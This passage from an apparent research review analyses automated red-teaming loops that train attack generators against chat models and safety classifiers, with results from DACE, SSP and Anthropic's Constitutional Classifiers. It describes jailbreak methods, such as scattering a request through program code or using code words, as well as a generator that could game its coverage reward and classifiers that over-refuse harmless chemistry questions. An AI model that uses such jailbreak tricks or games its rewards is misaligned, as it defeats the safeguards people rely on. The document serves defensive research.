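Success in finding failures also depended on the language model used to search, with smaller, cheaper models finding difficult inputs more effectively than larger ones under the same instructions. An unsuccessful search was therefore weak evidence of robustness, as in the Go experiments. Oj and colleagues suggest reporting how much money it takes to find a failure, which ranged from under a cent for one algorithm to about five dollars for another. They acknowledge that a high cost does not establish general robustness.

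### Asking only about cases near the boundary

A learner can settle on the wrong answer even when all its labels are correct. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) shows this with an example from active learning, in which the learner chooses which cases people label. A common rule is to label a few random cases, fit a classifier, and from then on label the case closest to the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier is least certain.

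In the example, all cases lie on a line in four groups, and the learner has to choose one threshold above which everything counts as positive. The example is abstract, but the position on the line could be a suspicion score and the positive class unwanted text, as in this table.

| Group, from low score to high | Share of all cases | True class | Threshold the learner finds | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
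| 1 | 45% | Harmless | All correct | All correct |
| 2 | 5% | Unwanted | Misses the whole group | All correct |
| 3 | 5% | Lower half harmless, upper half unwanted | All correct | Flags the harmless half |
| 4 | 45% | Unwanted | All correct | All correct |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

A small random sample will probably come entirely from the two large groups at the ends. The first threshold then falls between them, inside group 3, and so does the first text chosen for labeling. Its label moves the threshold slightly within group 3, where the next text is chosen too. The learner finds the exact point in group 3 where harmless text gives way to unwanted text, but it never requests labels from group 2 because it already classifies everything there as harmless with high confidence. Its error stays at 5 percent, twice the minimum, no matter how many more labels it receives.

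The total error understates the problem for a detector. The learner's threshold misses 9.5 percent of all unwanted text, while the best threshold misses none but raises some false alarms. Whether the learner gets stuck at its threshold depends on which cases happen to be in its first random sample. A sample of 10 has a 60 percent chance of containing nothing from group 2, while a sample of 100 has about a 0.6 percent chance.

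A generator-detector loop has one advantage over this learner because its cases come with an intended label, which lets the controller detect a confident mistake if the generator writes such a case. A loop that prefers cases of middling difficulty loses this advantage. In Hallucination Self-Play, for example, the generator gets no reward for a false claim that the detector never catches, so a whole group of such claims would be in the same position as group 2.

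Dasgupta and Hsu avoid the trap by grouping similar cases into clusters and labeling random cases from each. Their method samples a cluster less only after the labels show that nearly all of it belongs to one class. They also point out a weakness. Suppose two clusters each hold half of the data. The minority class makes up 5 percent of one and 50 percent of the other, and no finer grouping can separate the classes in the evenly mixed one. The method requests about ten times as many labels from the mixed cluster, where they can't help, while a few more from the cleaner one might have removed its remaining errors. Random sampling would do better here. A controller that follows miss rates likewise oversamples a category whose labels are random.

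### Three rounds, then no promise

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses loops in which people look for a model's errors and developers retrain it on them, as in the hate-speech and language-inference experiments. Its assumptions are generous. In every round, people find every error the current model makes on real cases. The next training mix gives equal shares to the original data and to each earlier model's errors. The final classifier is a majority vote among all the models.

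If training always produced a model that made no errors on its training mix, three rounds would be enough. Each new model would be right wherever an earlier one was wrong, so no two would share an error, and a majority vote of the three would always be correct.

Real training leaves some error. Suppose every model gets up to a share ε of its own training mix wrong, say 5 percent, and the original data match real use. The second model trains on a mix that is half original data and half errors of the first. It can stay within its 5 percent and still get 10 percent of those earlier errors wrong. The earlier errors are at most 5 percent of all cases, so at most 0.5 percent of all cases can fool both models. Adding up the three possible pairs among three models gives this limit:

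error of the majority vote after three rounds ≤ 8 × ε²

That is 2 percent when ε is 5 percent, and 0.08 percent when ε is 1 percent. The gain over a single model grows as training improves.

More rounds bring no further guarantee. For any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and votes, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the majority vote can still have an error of at least ε²/8. This happens through a kind of forgetting. If the mix has 20 equal parts, a model with a 5 percent error can fail on one entire part and still meet its target. The hall of fame in co-evolution is diluted in the same way.

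This is a worst case, so the team also simulated the loop with small models on CIFAR-10 images and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for language inference. They kept only examples that an earlier model had classified correctly, so a model with zero error was known to exist. Across 100 runs on the images and 50 on the sentences, the average error of the vote leveled off above zero. On the images, runs that started well stayed good, but additional rounds did not improve those that started badly.

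The theorem implies that more rounds alone cannot be relied on to push the error towards zero, but it allows progress to continue after round three. Wallace and colleagues, for example, ran 20 rounds and found that the advantage of attacks on a changing model appeared only after the fourth.

A more elaborate design with nine rounds lowers the guaranteed error, which now shrinks in proportion to ε³. The developers run three rounds, treat the majority vote as one model, collect its errors, and repeat the procedure twice more. Shirali and colleagues had hoped to get ε⁴ by squaring the earlier result, but they prove that this design cannot guarantee it. They consider deeper versions too complicated to organise.

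Random labels undo much of this. Suppose 10 percent of cases are labelled at random. Any model gets about half of them wrong, or 5 percent of all cases. If it also gets 1 percent of the properly labelled cases wrong, that adds 0.9 percent, so 85 percent of its apparent errors come from the random labels. If the next training mix is half original data and half those errors, 47 percent of it is randomly labelled after a single round. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that randomly labelled cases come to make up a substantial part of the training mix whenever their share exceeds the model's ordinary error. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, checkers failed to confirm about half of the apparent errors in later rounds, which suggests how quickly such noise can build up without a label gate.

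### Training on one mix and working on another

Steering deliberately makes the training data differ from the cases the detector is used on. Whether this does harm depends on whether the text alone determines the correct label. If it does, a sufficiently flexible detector can learn the label from any mix that contains enough similar texts. If the label depends on something hidden, such as the sender's purpose, the detector can only learn how often such a text is harmful in the steered data, which may differ from how often it is harmful in use.

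Suppose that in real use, thieves send 10 percent of requests for help getting into a locked account and owners send the other 90 percent. The detector misses the thieves, so the controller raises their share of these requests in the training data to 60 percent. The detector learns that such a request is more likely harmful than not and starts to flag it. The miss rate falls to zero and every training label is correct, but the detector now stops every owner along with every thief.

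Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, study this problem for agents that learn from a curriculum and call it curriculum-induced covariate shift. The standard correction gives each case a weight:

importance weight = p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here x is the whole case, including the sender's purpose, p(x) is how often it occurs in real use, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the training data. A thief's request gets a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.17, and an owner's gets 0.90 ÷ 0.40, or 2.25. In the weighted data, thieves' requests make up 0.60 × 0.17, or 10 percent, the same share as in real use.

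The correction needs an estimate of p(x), which a closed loop can't supply because the frequency of real cases has to be measured outside the loop. It also fails when q(x) is zero. No weight can restore a category that the generator never writes or a group that the learner never asks about, like group 2 in the example by Dasgupta and Hsu. When q(x) is very small, a few cases carry large weights, and the result depends on which ones happened to be in the batch.

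Applying the weights everywhere would also cancel the steering, and a developer may want rare attacks to count for more than their frequency because they do more damage. One possible compromise is to train on the steered data and use the real frequencies only to decide how suspicious a text must be before the detector flags it.

### Models that learn from their own output

The results so far assume that the source of new cases does not deteriorate. But a generator can deteriorate when it learns from text that earlier generators wrote, which is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) made this argument widely known. According to the summary of the research in *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026), such models lose rare but valid cases first, and their text stays fluent long after its accuracy has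 begun to fall.

Chance alone is enough to start the process. If one kind of attack makes up 1 percent of a generator's output, a batch of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none of it. A new generator that learns only from this batch cannot write that kind, so no later batch will contain it either. Losses of this sort are permanent, and they add up. If each generator exactly copies the frequencies in the last batch, the chance that two random cases are of different kinds shrinks on average like this:

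expected variety after a round = variety before × (1 − 1 ÷ batch size)

Half the variety is lost after about 69 rounds with batches of 100, and after about 3,500 rounds with batches of 5,000. Sampling alone therefore removes variety slowly when batches are large, so if a large-batch loop collapses within a few rounds, there must be other causes, such as selection by a reward or errors in training.

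It matters a great deal whether new data replace the old or join them. The simplest case is estimating an average. A first batch of real data gives an estimate with some expected squared error, e. Under replacement, each new batch comes from the latest estimate and adds its own error of the same size, so the total after k rounds is k × e. Under accumulation, the k-th batch is only one part in k of the data, and its error shrinks by a factor of k²:

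total error with accumulation = e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) < 1.65 × e

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) proves that, in linear regression, error stays bounded if each round's synthetic data is added to the existing data. After 100 rounds, the error is less than 1.65 times the original, compared with 100 times if each round's data replaces the previous data.

Accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit but does not reduce it. The total never falls below e, because the synthetic batches contain no information about the world beyond what was in the real batch. Accumulated data also preserve every wrong label. As Myakala and colleagues note, keeping real data alongside synthetic data requires knowing which is which. This is difficult for text from the web, but in a deliberate loop developers can easily tag each case as the generator produces it.

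These results apply only if the generator or the labels depend on the loop's earlier output. HASTE used GPT-4o to write every attack and never retrained it, so its generator could not collapse in this way, although reusing earlier misses as seeds is a weaker form of feedback. Training a detector on synthetic text is recursive only when the detector's own verdicts serve as labels for its next training set, or when the generator trains on its earlier successes. In a small fine-tuning test with text from a single generation, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy due to synthetic data.

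### What a reviewer can add

A check on generated data can keep a recursive loop on course, depending on where the check comes from. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe any such check as a change in proportions:

share of an item after review = share before × chance of acceptance ÷ overall acceptance rate

If 30 percent of generated programs are wrong, a reviewer that accepts 90 percent of the correct programs and 20 percent of the wrong ones reduces the share of wrong programs to about 9 percent among those it accepts. A reviewer that accepts 95 percent of both leaves the share at 30 percent. Song and colleagues prove more generally that a model's review of its own output has no effect when its acceptance rate is the same for everything it is likely to write, which they call the rubber-stamp regime.

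They also prove that an AI reviewer that closely imitates a fixed human standard produces a similar dataset. If the reviewer's chance of accepting an item never differs from the human standard's by more than ε, and the human standard accepts at least a share z of the output, the two reviewed datasets differ by at most 2ε ÷ z, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (nothing in common). With ε at 0.05 and z at 0.5, the limit is 0.2. If the human standard accepts only 10 percent, the limit is 1, so a strict standard needs a much more accurate imitation. The condition has to hold for every possible item, including the strange ones that a deteriorating generator starts to write.

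The experiments support the theory less clearly than the paper's conclusion suggests. The team trained four code-writing models on their own programs for five rounds, with 5,000 programs per round. Outside review meant either checking that a program compiled or applying fixed rules on length and repetition. In self-review, the model scored its own programs and kept the best quarter. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each kind of review, it includes only the version with the best final score on HumanEval+.

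| Model and test | At the start | No review | Outside review | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
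| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 17.5 |

Every model ended far below its starting point under every kind of review. Three of the four models did best on HumanEval+ with self-review, and two did best on MBPP+ with no review. Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that stable recursive training needs outside verification. That may be true, but these results don't establish it, since outside review didn't produce stability either.

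Part of the explanation is that the outside checks tested very little. For Qwen2.5-Coder in the last round, the compile check raised the share of accepted programs that run from 33 to 90 percent, but a gate protects only the property it checks, and a program that runs can still give the wrong answer. The comparison was also uneven, because self-review picked 5,000 programs from 20,000 candidates, while the compile check needed only about 5,600 candidates. The experiment never had the reviewer run real correctness tests, which would have been the closest equivalent to a good label gate.

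Song and colleagues also model narrowing. They treat generated programs as points in a space and assume that each round multiplies the spread of those points in each direction by a fixed factor. If one direction keeps 99 percent of its spread per round and another keeps 90 percent, the ratio between their variances grows by 21 percent each round and almost sevenfold in ten. According to the printed proposition, this ratio settles at a fixed value in most cases, but in this example it grows without limit. The mechanism is plausible, but it follows from the assumption of constant factors, which may not hold in real training.

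In the position paper *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) names three conditions a closed system would need to meet to keep improving. The feedback must be informative enough and aligned with what the system's designers want, the data must cover a broad enough range of experience, and the system must have enough capacity and computing power. Schaul assumes that computing power will not be the obstacle and concentrates on feedback and coverage.

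For a detector, aligned feedback means labels that match what people would count as unwanted, and broad coverage includes categories nobody has listed. Neither condition has a numerical threshold for how accurate the labels or how broad the coverage must be.

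## Trials of safeguards against narrowing and forgetting

DACE, the system built by Yu and colleagues, trains a generator to rewrite requests into attacks and a chat model to refuse them. The two take turns, 15 training steps at a time, for ten rounds. To limit narrowing, the generator earns extra reward for kinds of attack that are still rare. The chat model trains on old attacks alongside new ones to limit forgetting.

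The generator also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious, and earns a reward if the chat model refuses them. Before the loop starts, the generator learns from about 40,000 example rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the loop depends on a stronger outside model.

### A reward for rare kinds of attack

DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories, such as privacy and hate, and 10 styles, such as slang, role play and misspellings. The generator must name one of the 120 cells with each attack. An archive stores the successful attacks, and the coverage reward depends on how much a new attack would even out the archive:

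coverage reward = entropy the attack adds to the archive ÷ most entropy any one attack could add

Suppose the archive has three cells, with 6, 3 and 1 attacks. A new attack in the smallest cell earns the full reward of 1, and one in the middle cell earns 0.19. One in the largest cell earns 0 because it would make the archive less even. Without the division, the reward would shrink as the archive grew, because a single attack hardly changes the entropy of a large archive. If an attack fails, the generator receives half the coverage reward.

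The styles come from *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), by Samvelyan and colleagues, which also used an archive sorted by kind of attack. According to Yu and colleagues, that system altered stored prompts to attack a fixed model and did not train the generator. DACE turns the same kind of archive into a training reward while the chat model also learns.

### Re-testing old attacks

Each step of the chat model's training uses 64 new attacks and 32 from the archive. The chat model writes four answers to each. If any answer to an archived attack is unsafe, DACE records a success for that attack, and otherwise a failure. It then estimates how dangerous the attack still is:

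estimated threat = (1 + successes) ÷ (2 + successes + failures)

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. An attack enters the archive with one success and no failures, which gives an estimate of 0.67. One failure lowers the estimate to 0.50, and a second lowers it to 0.40. DACE removes an attack when its estimate is below 0.45 and it has more than two results, so it removes this one after the second failure.

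DACE uses Thompson sampling to choose which attacks to replay. It draws a random number from each attack's distribution and replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws. An attack with one success and no failures has the same estimate as one with 11 successes and 5 failures, but its chance of a draw above 0.9 is 19 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for the well-tested attack. DACE therefore re-tests uncertain cases more often. At the start of each round, it multiplies all success and failure counts by 0.9 to give old results less weight as the chat model changes.

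The published settings allow few replays for such careful tracking. Ten rounds of 15 steps, with 32 replays per step, give 4,800 replays, and the archive can hold 4,000 attacks. If it is close to full, most attacks get only one or two re-tests. The archive's average estimate stayed between about 0.6 and 0.7, which Yu and colleagues cite as a sign that replay keeps confirming which attacks are dangerous. But the average would look much the same with hardly any re-testing, because without re-tests an attack's estimate starts at 0.67 and is still 0.61 after five rounds of decay.

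The removal rule can also discard attacks that still work. If an attack succeeds on one answer in ten, there is a 43 percent chance that eight answers in a row will be safe, and DACE would then discard the attack.

### Results on unfamiliar attacks and harmless requests

Yu and colleagues compare DACE with two earlier co-training methods, Self-RedTeam (from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*) and MAGIC, a predecessor of DACE by many of the same researchers. The table shows how often five automated attack methods not used in training got a harmful answer from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 320 HarmBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

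| Attack method | Before training | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR, which rewrites the prompt after each reply | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| TAP, which tries several rewrites in parallel | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves a population of prompts | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% | 22.2% |
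| AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% | 42.8% |

DACE did best in every row, but with 320 requests and one training run, only its leads over MAGIC on PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are clearly larger than sampling error. The average lead was 4.3 points on this model, 6.9 on a larger Qwen model and 11.3 on a Llama model. Part of this lead could come from extra training, since replay gives DACE's chat model 50% more prompts per step than MAGIC's.

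The trained models still answered most of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, which resemble harmful ones, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. Averaged over three training runs, the Qwen model answered 94.1 percent of them after DACE and 94.2 percent after MAGIC, compared with 94.0 percent before training. The Llama model answered 90.8 percent before training, 89.4 percent after DACE and 93.2 percent after MAGIC. The drop after DACE did not appear when GPT-4o judged the same models.

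The choice of judge matters even more for WildJailbreak, the largest test, which consists of 2,000 disguised harmful requests. According to Qwen3Guard, which supplied the reward during training, 6.8 percent of these attacks succeeded against the Qwen model after DACE and 19.8 percent after MAGIC. The figures were 25.7 and 26.2 percent with GPT-4o as judge, and 25.7 and 46.7 percent with WildGuard. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the very low rates are a product of the training judge. They maintain that DACE's margin over MAGIC survives a change of judge, but on this test it shrank from 13 points to half a point under GPT-4o.

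### What each part adds

The ablations switch off one part of DACE at a time. They use WildJailbreak with the training judge, so they show how much of the same 13-point lead depends on each part. In the table, grid coverage is the share of the 120 cells with at least one attack in the archive at the end of training. For each run, the last column shows how many of 4,000 attacks archived around step 100 still worked on that run's final chat model.

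| Version | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Grid coverage | Old attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 94.5% | – | – |
| Replay, but no grid or coverage reward | 17.8% | 92.0% | – | – |
| Grid and replay, but no coverage reward | 15.0% | 92.4% | 34.7% | 9.4% |
| Grid and coverage reward, but no replay | 16.0% | 90.0% | 99.1% | 24.5% |
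| Everything except the initial examples | 30.1% | 96.8% | 95.0% | 9.7% |
| Full DACE | 6.8% | 94.0% | 100% | 7.3% |

Yu and colleagues added MAGIC's parts one at a time and attribute 2.0 points of the gain to replay, 2.8 to the grid and 8.2 to the coverage reward. They note that a different order would give different shares. Replay adds only 2 points when it comes first, but removing it from the full system lowers performance by 9.2 points. The remedies for narrowing and forgetting evidently work better together, which makes sense because a varied archive gives replay more to preserve. Each ablation is a single run, and MAGIC's results varied by about 1.6 points between runs, so the smallest gains could be chance.

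Each safeguard mainly affected the problem it was meant for. Without the coverage reward, the archive never filled much more than a third of the grid. Without replay, the archive filled almost the whole grid, but old attacks worked more than three times as often as in the full system.

However, the last column does not strictly measure forgetting. Every archived attack had succeeded at least once, so a success rate of 24.5 percent may mean that the chat model learned to refuse these attacks and then lost the ability, or that it never fully learned to refuse them. The result would probably not count as forgetting under the same paper's formal definition, which requires old attacks to succeed more often than they originally did. Testing a chat model from the middle of the run would show which happened. Yu and colleagues tested saved versions of the full system against one another, and no chat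 model failed on more than 1.88 percent of attacks from an earlier generator, but they give no such comparison for the version without replay.

The version without the initial examples shows that a developer who monitors only coverage and retention can miss a weak defence. This version covered 95 percent of the grid and resisted old attacks almost as well as the full system, but it had the worst defence in the table, even worse than MAGIC's, probably because its generator was weaker.

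### What full coverage leaves out

The generator earns the coverage reward for the cell it names, so it could name a rare cell and write an ordinary attack. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had a separate classifier label 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. Its labels matched the generator's on both category and style for 94 to 96 percent of the attacks, with no decline over time. The mismatched attacks did not cluster in rare cells or earn more coverage reward than the others.

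This is good evidence against outright cheating, but agreement on a label does not make an attack new. A few slang words may be enough for both models to label an attack "slang", even if its underlying trick is the same as in earlier attacks. In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacks reached 88 percent of the cells and MAGIC's reached 46 percent, but DACE's were spread so unevenly that their entropy was barely higher, equivalent to equal use of about 32 cells, compared with 29 for MAGIC. The average similarity between attacks was also nearly the same, at 0.326 and 0.331. DACE's final archive was much more varied, equivalent to equal use of about 74 cells. DACE seems to preserve variety mainly in its archive, while the generator's current output remains fairly concentrated.

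Yu and colleagues did not measure attack diversity retention, which compares attacks on the same request before and after training. They could therefore have missed narrowing within a cell, just as someone counting only attack families would miss it in Tava's third run.

Full coverage also gives no information about attacks outside the grid. The researchers left out sexual content, one of the 14 categories in the list they started from, because the training judge too often flagged harmless prompts about it. They argue that the grid limits only the reward, since the generator can write any text and an attack that fits no cell just earns no coverage reward. But another part of the reward penalises any attack that does not name a valid cell, so the generator has to misdescribe such an attack or lose points.

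The grid also leaves out attacks spread over several messages, because each cell describes a single rewrite. One test tried ten multi-message strategies on each of 158 harmful requests. Before training, at least one strategy succeeded for 94.9 percent of the requests. This fell to 85.4 percent after training with MAGIC and 79.1 percent with DACE, so what the chat model learned carried over only partly to these attacks.

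### Other rewards for variety

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reward variety without a grid. The Nvidia team trained a generator to pursue goals described in plain language, such as getting a chat model to write malware. They first collected attacks from the untrained generator, then during training added a reward term that favoured attacks whose embeddings were unlike those in the collection.

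In one setting, the term slightly lowered success on the goals used in training but raised it on unfamiliar goals, and successful attacks were more varied than the untrained generator's. In another setting, which had worked best without the term, training collapsed and the generator rarely succeeded. Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the collapse but suggest that better settings might prevent it. They gave success and variety equal weight and ran each setting only once.

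The variety reward measures distance from the old attacks but not from other new ones, so a generator could earn the full reward by finding one unusual attack and repeating it. DACE prevents this at the level of cells, since repeating an attack fills its cell and lowers the reward. The target in the Nvidia study also never changed, so the study provides no evidence on whether more varied attacks would have trained a better defender.

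Co-training alone does not always keep attacks varied, although some researchers consider it sufficient. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* presents a map of embeddings in which attacks from a co-trained generator are more spread out than those from a generator trained alone. But DACE without its coverage reward was still co-training when its archive stalled at about 35 percent of the grid, and Tava's comparison suggests that co-training delays narrowing but does not prevent it.

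### A simpler form of replay

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use replay in a system called SSP, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who trained the adversary against KataGo.) A judge rates each answer, and the system stores prompts on which the defender earned a low reward, as well as requests for which the attacker could not write a working attack. It replays the entries with the highest priority:

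priority = (1 − latest reward) + c × √(ln N ÷ (n + 1))

N is the number of stored entries, n is how often the system has replayed this one, and c sets the weight given to rarely replayed entries. With 1,000 entries and c at 1, the second term is 2.6 for an entry the system has never replayed, while the first term cannot exceed 1. So unless c is small, the system mostly replays the entries it has replayed least.

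Each re-test overwrites the old reward, and SSP removes an entry once its reward reaches a threshold. Yu and colleagues object that one lucky refusal can hide a dangerous attack. If an attack works 30 percent of the time and the re-test uses a single answer, SSP has a 70 percent chance of removing it at the first re-test. DACE would need eight safe answers in a row to remove it, and the chance of that is about 6 percent.

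SSP's ablations separate replay from the priority rule. The table gives the average success rate of six attack methods, calculated from the published results.

| Base model | No replay | Replay without the priority rule | Full SSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Vicuna | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Replay helped all four models, and adding the priority rule usually helped further. The version without the priority rule did slightly better in four of the 24 comparisons, three of them on Mistral, although Wang and colleagues say that the full system was best against every attack. The tests used outside attack methods rather than the model's own earlier attacks, so they are evidence that replay makes a model more robust, but not that it prevents forgetting. In another test, SSP refused about 25 percent of harmless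 requests, fewer than four rival defences did. Without a figure for the undefended models, the test can't show how many of those refusals the training caused.

### What would carry over to a detector

The coverage reward needs only a list of categories and a record of successes, so developers could use it unchanged with a detector. They could also use DACE's disguised harmless requests to find false alarms.

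Replay would be simpler for a detector than for a chat model. DACE needs probabilities because a chat model can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time. A detector that gives a text a fixed score doesn't have this randomness, and scoring a text takes much less compute than writing four answers. Developers could re-score the whole archive after every round, without Thompson sampling, and see exactly which old cases the detector misses again.

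Wrong labels would do more damage, because a detector that correctly passes a harmless prompt mislabelled as an attack appears to have missed an attack. The prompt would stay in the archive as long as the detector kept judging it correctly. Suppose an archive holds 900 real attacks and 100 mislabelled harmless prompts. If the detector learns to catch 80 percent of the attacks and the loop removes them, 180 attacks and the same 100 harmless prompts remain, and the share of wrong labels rises from 10 to 36 percent. Developers would therefore need to check labels before a case enters the archive as well as before training.

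### Real data, rotation and stopping rules

The main experiments by Yu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Padmakumar and colleagues do not test other obvious safeguards: mixing in more real data, rotating several models, and stopping when an outside score gets worse.

The closest trial of real data as a safeguard is HASTE's, which mixed original seeds with ones the detector had missed. The mix made no clear difference to the final detector, but it changed the generator's input rather than the amount of real text the detector trained on. A direct trial would keep the training set the same size, vary the share of real labelled text in it, and measure misses and false alarms on a test set from outside the loop.

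MAGIC's generator shows why rotation might help. Against four chat models it had never trained with, its attacks succeeded 33.5 percent of the time before training, 43.9 percent after 150 training steps and 14.3 percent after 300. It had apparently specialised so much in attacking its training partner that it lost much of its ability to attack other models. DACE's generator also trained with a single partner, yet it improved from 63.5 to 67.7 percent between steps 150 and 300, so a coverage reward may provide some of the benefit expected from rotation. Padmakumar and colleagues trained separate generators against three different chat models, but never one generator against all three.

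The same figures support using tests from outside the loop to decide when to stop training, since a developer who tested MAGIC's generator on unfamiliar models would have kept the version from step 150. The Nvidia study also supports this. Its generator with the best score on familiar goals averaged an attack success rate of 85 percent on those goals and 29.4 percent on unfamiliar ones, while another generator averaged 37.8 percent on the unfamiliar goals. For some unfamiliar goals, success peaked before training ended, while results on familiar goals were still improving. However, a score used to decide when to stop becomes part of the steering, so developers who use one need a second out-of-loop test set for the final result.

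## Evidence from deployed systems and competitions

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described how they use generated attacks to strengthen their products, and Amazon has run a contest in which university teams attacked and defended coding assistants. In these efforts, only Anthropic trained a detector, while the other two companies and the contest's defending teams trained the assistant itself.

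### Anthropic's written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two detectors meant to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it midway.

Both learn from synthetic data that follows a set of written rules, called a constitution. The rules list harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as school chemistry. A model without safety training writes questions on every topic, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Further steps remove refusals and multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or inserting them into known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

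None of this depends on what the classifiers miss. Their failures entered the training data through automated red teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another system and reuses the successful ones as examples for its next attempts. Many attacks counted as successful had not drawn an answer to the dangerous question, and training on them made the classifiers block harmless prompts. Anthropic therefore counted an attack only if the answer it drew overlapped enough with the one a model without safety training gave when asked the question directly.

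The surviving attacks and a similar number of harmless questions about the same topics made up less than 2 percent of the training data. Sharma and colleagues report that these examples improved the prototype, but they left them out of a later version because the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the harmful topics and made the labels noisy.

The team also tried a loop to reduce false alarms. When the current classifier blocked a harmless topic too often, they added that topic to the constitution and retrained the classifier. This reduced false alarms in preliminary experiments, but the paper gives no figures for them. Anthropic's staff appear to have closed both loops by hand, since they decided which attacks and topics to add.

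The prototype blocked about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. The later version used a smaller model and a much longer list of harmless topics. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Some users are affected much more than this average suggests, because the classifiers wrongly flagged 26 percent of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions.

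In Anthropic's automated tests, the later version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 percent to below 5 percent. The team had set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its own jailbreak collection, so the result may slightly overstate the classifiers' performance.

Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, these outside testers attacked the prototype that blocked 44 percent of traffic, so their strong result and the low false-alarm rate come from different classifiers. Sharma and colleagues also ran an improved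 classifier on a sample of the testers' old prompts, and it stopped more of them, but the testers had not written those prompts to defeat it.

### A blind spot that more data could not fix

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further attacks on the pair of classifiers exposed two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless material, such as the functions of a program, and have Claude reassemble it. An attacker could also ask Claude to answer in code words, for example by naming a food flavouring in place of a dangerous substance.

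The classifier that reads answers never receives the question. When an answer looks like a recipe and only the question shows what the ingredients stand for, the classifier lacks the information it needs to label the answer correctly. The same problem arose with the thieves and owners who asked for help with a locked account. More synthetic answers would not solve this, so Anthropic instead gave one classifier the whole exchange. The existing input classifier could classify whole exchanges without any special training.

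To save computing power, the team then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of the more demanding one. In the final design, this first classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal values Claude already computes while answering. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores.

The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

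| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Compute, older pair = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

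The saving in compute is large and hard to dispute. The other improvements are smaller than they appear in the paper's summary. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the earlier 0.38 percent, but their rebuilt version of the older pair refused only 0.073 percent. The final design also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

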